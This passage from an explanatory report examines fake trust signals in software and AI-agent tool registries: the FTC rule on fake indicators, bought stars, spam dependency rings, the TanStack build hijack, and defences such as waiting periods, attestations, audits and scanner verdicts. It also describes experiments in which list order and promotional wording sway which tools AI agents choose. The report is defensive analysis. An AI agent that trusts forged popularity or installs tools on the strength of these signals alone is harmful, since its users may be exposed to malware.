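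The FTC's rule defines an indicator as any metric the public uses to judge an individual's or entity's social media influence, such as followers, likes, saves and views. The rule doesn't mention GitHub stars, but the FTC explained that the list is not exhaustive. A star is similar to a like or a save, and GitHub also lets users follow one another. Stars from bots or invented people would clearly meet the rule's definition of "fake".

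A defendant could argue that a star measures interest in software, not its owner's influence, and that GitHub isn't social media. The rule doesn't define social media, but the FTC's explanation assumes that fake indicators appear "on a social media site". The rule still plausibly covers a startup that buys thousands of stars to impress customers or investors, but no court appears to have decided the question.

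The case is weaker for downloads and installs. They resemble views and plays, but npm and skills.sh look much less like social media than GitHub does. The FTC also chose not to cover metrics the public can't see, even if they give someone an advantage in an algorithm, so the rule wouldn't cover faking a hidden download count that only affects search results.

The FTC rule probably doesn't cover gifts for stars either. A consumer group asked the FTC to cover rewards for engagement from real accounts, and the FTC replied that such rewards aren't always deceptive and were beyond the scope of the rule. A campaign like OceanBase's can therefore violate GitHub's policies without violating the rule.

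Buyers are liable only if they knew or should have known that the followers or stars were fake, which gives honest developers some protection. According to FTC staff, a company that pays for a promotional campaign and unknowingly gets fake followers isn't liable unless there were warning signs. A developer should also be safe if a rival secretly bought fake stars for the developer's project. The rival might escape liability too, because the rule for buyers concerns people who misrepresent "their" own influence, but the seller could still be liable.

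Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real*. If every fake star counted as a separate violation, an order of 100 could lead to a penalty of $5.3 million, but it is unclear whether a court would count them that way.

So far, enforcement has focused on reviews. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, and the letter template also mentions the ban on fake indicators. *Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026) describes the first two public cases, from April and May 2026. One involved a supplement that supposedly made children taller, and the other involved a company that advertised fictitious home repair businesses. Both companies allegedly used fake reviews, and neither case concerned software.

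Even if stars fall outside the rule, selling them could violate the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices. Before the rule, the FTC had warned that companies break the law when they give others the means to deceive consumers, and gave fake followers as an example. But a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money in cases that don't involve a specific rule.

Competitors can't sue under the FTC rule, but they may be able to use the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising that harms their sales or reputation. *A ‘Psy Op’ in Indie Rock*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, suggests that a musician could plausibly bring such a case against a rival with fake fans. A developer who lost customers to a product with bought stars could make a similar argument, but would have to show that the stars caused the loss.

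## Trust signals that are harder to fake

Detection and penalties make counts harder to fake. A registry can also show evidence that is harder to fake in the first place. Readers can compare these alternatives by what they show, how hard they are to forge, how they fail, and whether an agent can check them.

### Use by other projects

A package's dependents are the packages that need it to run. A plain count of dependents is one of the easiest numbers to fake, even though a dependent looks like better evidence than a star because somebody built software on the package and would probably notice if it stopped working.

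Dependency counts are easy to inflate because, as *what happened to tea* (2026) points out, a package name is free to register and a dependency is one line in a file. Tea, a blockchain project, offered open-source developers cryptocurrency based on measures of how much other people used their packages. In February 2024, it opened a trial in which developers earned points that would later convert to tokens. The spam began immediately, and new npm packages soon appeared at more than seven times the normal daily rate. Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* estimates that tea spam made up about five in seven of the new packages on npm over six months.

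Amazon researchers had found more than 150,000 npm packages linked to the token farming scheme by November 12, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. Some depended on one another in circles. If 200 packages each list all the others as dependencies, every package has 199 dependents, even if nobody uses any of them. AWS describes the packages as self-replicating, but Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, rejects reports that called the campaign a worm and attributes it to the same kind of scripts and accounts that had been inflating dependent counts for nearly two years.

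These spammers were trying to collect tokens rather than attack users, and Phylum had found no ordinary malware in the packages. But an attacker could use the same method to make a malicious package look essential.

Measures of network centrality are harder to fool because they take into account which packages depend on a tool, not just how many. He and colleagues suggest that GitHub use such measures to highlight real adoption. A well-known one is PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. For packages, it would work like this:

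score(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of score(j)/deps(j) over all packages j that depend on i

Here N is the number of packages in the registry, deps(j) is the number of packages that j depends on, and d is usually 0.85. Every package starts with a small score of (1 − d)/N and passes most of its score to the packages it depends on. One dependent with a high score can therefore raise a package's score more than hundreds of obscure ones.

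But fake packages also get the starting score. If an attacker creates 1,000 packages that depend only on one malicious tool, that tool scores 851 times as much as a package without dependents. A registry can prevent this with an asymmetric version that gives the starting score only to projects it already trusts. The attacker then has to make the tool a direct or indirect dependency of a trusted project.

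A high centrality score is much harder to fake, but it doesn't protect users if an attacker later takes over the tool, as happened with keyv. It is also of little use for most MCP servers and skills, because people usually install them directly instead of building other packages on them. An agent can look up a package's dependents, but the registry would have to calculate and publish the centrality scores.

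### Stars weighted by account history

He and colleagues also propose giving more weight to stars from active users or from developers who have adopted the software, and silently ignoring stars from suspicious accounts. They compare this to Yelp's review filtering and the reputation system on Stack Overflow, the programming Q&A site.

If a star's weight grew in proportion to the age of the account that gave it, reaching full value after a year, 50 of the bought stars in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* would have counted as about three, because the accounts behind them were about three weeks old.

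A seller could get around this rule by keeping accounts for a year, then using them for every order. Some attackers could avoid the wait by buying accounts. He et al. cite a report of GitHub accounts for sale on the dark web. Activity is somewhat harder to fake than age, but a script can generate it.

GitHub has closed the lists of who starred each repository, so agents and other outsiders can no longer calculate these weights. GitHub would have to publish the weighted totals.

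### Age and waiting periods

An attacker can fake a project's age by waiting, as the owner of temp1 showed, or more quickly by taking over an old project. A waiting period for each new version is harder to get around, because the attacker has to publish the malware and keep it undetected until the period ends.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing npm and PyPI packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new versions would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining version is unknown.

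These figures may be too optimistic for obscure tools, which fewer people and scanners check. Waiting a week wouldn't have helped against omnicogg, for example, which stayed on ClawHub for months. Waiting also delays security fixes unless the user makes exceptions for them.

Package managers including npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv now offer waiting periods, as does Dependabot, the GitHub service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted a waiting period within ten months of the feature's release. Seven days was the most common choice. Warnings from automated security tools had prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, which suggests that many developers will set a wait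 if a tool recommends it. The study did not measure whether the waits stopped any attacks.

The settings can also fail without warning. One repository had the line "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4". Dependabot didn't recognize it, so updates arrived without delay. Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but they accept a newer version if no older one fits. Users get a strict wait only if they set it themselves.

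An agent can easily apply a waiting period if the registry records when it received each version. The dates in a skill's Git history are not enough, because Git lets authors set any date.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), measures how carefully a project seems to work. It checks a GitHub repository for up to 18 security practices, such as reviewing code before accepting it, and scores each from 0 to 10. The total is an average weighted by risk:

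total = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

The weights are 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. Suppose only three checks applied: branch protection, which restricts changes to the main code (7.5), a security policy (5) and a license (2.5). A project with only a license would score (10 × 2.5)/15, or about 1.7.

The evidence on whether higher scores mean fewer vulnerabilities has changed. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found that npm and PyPI packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities, but its models explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation.

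Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found the opposite in 146,951 npm repositories. When they matched repositories of similar age, size and popularity, those with above-median scores had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute the earlier result partly to the small sample of 2,422 packages and to the inclusion of old vulnerabilities that projects might have fixed long before.

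The newer study is more convincing, but it can't show that the practices caused the difference. Teams with more money or expertise may follow more of the practices and also write safer code. Scorecard's total normally includes a check for known, unfixed vulnerabilities, so part of the association could come from how the score is calculated. In the matched comparison, however, repositories with high scores took longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. Repositories with more code review had more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find more of them.

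Both studies concern accidental flaws, so they don't show whether Scorecard can identify malicious projects. An attacker can add a license and a security policy in minutes, and can use a second account to approve changes. The check for active maintenance requires a project to be at least 90 days old, which an attacker can meet by waiting.

An agent can run Scorecard or look up published results. Like a star count, the score applies to the whole repository, not to individual tools in it.

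### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a published file. npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). They are still uncommon, with adoption rates of 2.0 to 6.6 percent across npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, the main registry for the Ruby language, according to *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026). Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found attestations for 51.4 percent of a sample of popular packages and 25.9 percent of a random sample.

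Attestations help against impersonation. A user who knows that Tomek Korbak wrote the real Oura Ring server could reject a copy whose attestation names someone else's repository. But an attestation proves only origin, not good intent, because anyone can build malware in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it at no cost.

Getting an attestation that names another project's repository is much harder, but attackers managed it in May 2026 with TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, describes three steps:

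1. The attackers opened a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the project's own access.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release process used later.
3. During a release, the altered files took a temporary credential from the build machine's memory, and the attackers used it to publish malware.

Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The attestations were valid and named the correct repository and workflow, so a user who checked them would have found nothing wrong. SLSA concludes that a build service with stricter isolation between builds would have prevented the attack. The builds that published the malware also failed, but standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the build succeeded.

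A missing attestation can also be a warning sign. An optional pnpm policy rejects any version that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version of the same package. When Santos-Grueiro applied it to the 41 malicious versions, it flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never had such evidence, so there was nothing to compare. With the access they had, the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 past the policy by adding evidence of their own.

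The policy also blocks legitimate releases. Of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install under it, and 14 of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Combining the policy with a strict one-day wait would have blocked all 41 malicious versions, though attackers who expected both defenses might have acted differently.

An agent can verify an attestation's signature automatically, but it also needs to know which repository to expect. If it compares too many details with earlier releases, it will raise many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro found that an exact comparison of signers would have triggered an alert for 75.8 percent of packages with at least two signed releases, mostly because the signer's identity includes a branch or release name. Leaving out that name reduced the share to 13.9 percent.

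### Audits and scanner verdicts

An audit gives users a named person's or organization's judgment of the code, which an attestation can't provide. Mozilla's cargo-vet lets organizations that use Rust packages record their audits and rely on audits by others they trust. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) lists Google, Mozilla and the Bytecode Alliance, an industry group, among the organizations that publish audits.

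An attacker with 1,000 accounts could publish 1,000 favorable audits, but the audits would have no effect unless users had chosen to trust those accounts. The attacker would instead have to deceive or bribe a trusted auditor, or steal that auditor's account. The main weakness is that most tools will never get an audit, because careful reading takes expert time. Combining audits with other data could also reintroduce fake counts. Cargo Sherlock, a program that calculates a "trust cost" for Rust packages, collects download counts and GitHub stars alongside audit reports.

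A tool can become unsafe after it passes an audit, even if its own files never change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company SafeDep in which a harmless script requested a Python package without specifying a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that package after the audit, too late for any auditor to find it, and the script would download it the next time it ran. Before relying on an audit, an agent should check that the audit covers the exact files it is about to install, and that those files specify the version of everything they download.

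Scans cost far less than audits, so a registry can scan almost every tool. But ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered, and Xiong and Zhang estimate that the scanners caught only 22 to 61 percent of the skills that human reviewers flagged in a small pool. Attackers can often run the same scanners and revise a file until it passes, so a clean result doesn't prove that a tool is safe. A verdict should include a hash of the scanned files so that an agent can confirm that it applies to the version on offer.

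### Comparing the cost of forgery

| Signal | What it shows | What forging it takes | How it fails | Can an agent check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dependents | Other packages list the tool | A script | Fake packages depend on one another | Yes |
| Centrality based on trusted projects | Established projects rely on the tool | Adoption by a trusted project | Few agent tools have dependents; takeovers | Only if the registry publishes it |
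| Weighted stars | Interest from established accounts | Old or active accounts, which are reusable | Sellers keep or buy old accounts | Only if GitHub publishes it |
| Project age | How long the project has existed | Patience | Malware added later; takeovers | Yes |
| Waiting period | A version has stayed up for some days | Malware that goes undetected for that long | Slow detection; late security fixes | Yes, using the registry's dates |
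| Scorecard | Visible security practices | Some setup, a second account and 90 days | Attackers can follow the practices too | Yes |
| Attestation | Where and how someone built a file | Nothing for one's own repository; a hijacked build for another's | Malicious source code; hijacked builds | Yes, if it knows the right repository |
| Audit | A named auditor approved a version | A deceived or bribed auditor, or a stolen account | Few audits; later downloads | Yes, with a list of trusted auditors |
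| Scanner verdict | The scanner found no problem | Revising files until they pass | Missed malware | Yes, using the hash |

At July 2024 prices, 1,000 stars cost between $100 and $1,620 from the sellers that He et al. found. Real dependents and an auditor's approval have no such price list, so the following comparison uses invented figures.

Suppose that an attacker has to do 40 hours of useful work for an established project before it will adopt the attacker's tool, and that an hour costs $50. Ten such dependents would cost $20,000. Suppose also that an audit costs $2,000 and that the auditor misses well-hidden malware 5 percent of the time. The attacker would then need 20 attempts on average:

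expected cost = cost of an audit / chance of passing = $2,000 / 0.05 = $40,000

The true cost would be higher, because each failed attempt could expose the attacker.

| Signal | Cost to a dishonest publisher | Cost to an honest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stars | $100 to $1,620 | Making something that 1,000 people want to star |
| 1,000 dependents of any kind | Almost nothing | Making something that 1,000 projects need |
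| Ten established dependents | $20,000 (invented) | Making something that ten good projects need |
| A named auditor's approval | $40,000 (invented) | $2,000 (invented) |

The audit meets Spence's condition because it costs a dishonest publisher 20 times as much as it costs an honest one. Stars probably cost honest publishers more, since earning 1,000 of them honestly is likely to take far more than $100 worth of work.

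Stars are also cheaper than audits for a publisher with many tools. The publisher of the 354 malicious skills on ClawHub could have put them all in one GitHub repository and bought 1,000 stars once. Separate audits for all 354 would have cost about $14 million on these assumptions.

These signals would not stop every attacker. The makers of the fake Solidity extension stole $500,000 from one developer, and an attacker who expected to steal that much could afford to spend $40,000 on an approval. An attacker who takes over an established project gets its dependents, age and Scorecard results without forging any of them.

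### Displaying the evidence

Registries also have to decide how to present this evidence. Some options have been at least partly tested, while others are only proposals.

One proposal is to show how a count has grown instead of just the total. A chart would show that a new skill gained 20,000 downloads in a few minutes, as Silverfort's did, but attackers could avoid a spike by spreading fake downloads over several weeks. A registry could also show who uses a tool, for example by naming established projects that rely on it. That would be harder to fake, but it could reveal which software a company runs, so the registry should ask before naming anyone.

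Another proposal is for listings to show separate facts, such as a tool's publication date, source repository, latest audit and number of installs, instead of one score. A combined score lets popularity make up for missing evidence of trust, as in Glama's ranking, where the second-place server had a trust score of zero. Separate facts avoid this problem, but they take longer to read, and some users may still look only at the largest number.

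Hiding counts has been only partly tested. In the song experiment by Salganik and colleagues, people who saw no download counts spread their downloads more evenly across songs. PyPI hides its counts, but nobody has shown that this makes its users safer. Hiding counts also removes a clue that helps people tell an original from a recent copy.

A registry could also keep its search order separate from its safety marks. Popularity could help users find useful tools, while marks would depend only on audits, waiting periods and similar checks. This remains a proposal, but an exploratory experiment by Wang suggests that agents respond to marks. A "Sponsored" label reduced the share of choices that went to a heavily promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect, of 12 points,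 on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A label on the tool itself may therefore work better than general advice, though nobody has run this test with a safety mark.

Structured fields have the most direct evidence. When Wang moved tools' limits from ordinary text into labeled fields and removed the sales language, GPT-5.4-nano chose the right tool for a 300 MB file in 70 percent of trials, up from 28 percent. With the same changes, both models Wang tested chose correctly every time for web searches. The fields also reduced the effect of the tool's position in the list on nano's choices. Removing the sales language helped the slightly larger GPT-5.4-mini, but adding the fields alone did not.

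The fields in these tests were accurate and described what each tool could do, not whether it was safe. In a real registry, a publisher could enter false limits, so the registry would need to check them. The registry could fill in other fields from its own records, such as the publication date, the repository named in the attestation, and the hash of the audited files. Wang did not test either step.

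Finally, Wang proposes that registries randomize the order of their listings, because the first of two identical tools got about 86 percent of the agents' choices. No one has tested this in a working registry. If a malicious copy had reached first place through fake downloads, a random order would reduce its share from 86 to 50 percent. But if the original had been first, it would raise the copy's share from 14 to 50 percent.

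An attacker could also publish nine copies of one honest tool and take nine of the ten places in the draw. Limiting each publisher to one place wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker could open nine accounts. Random order is therefore safer if the registry applies it only to tools that have passed the same checks, such as an audit or a waiting period, and lists the rest below them.
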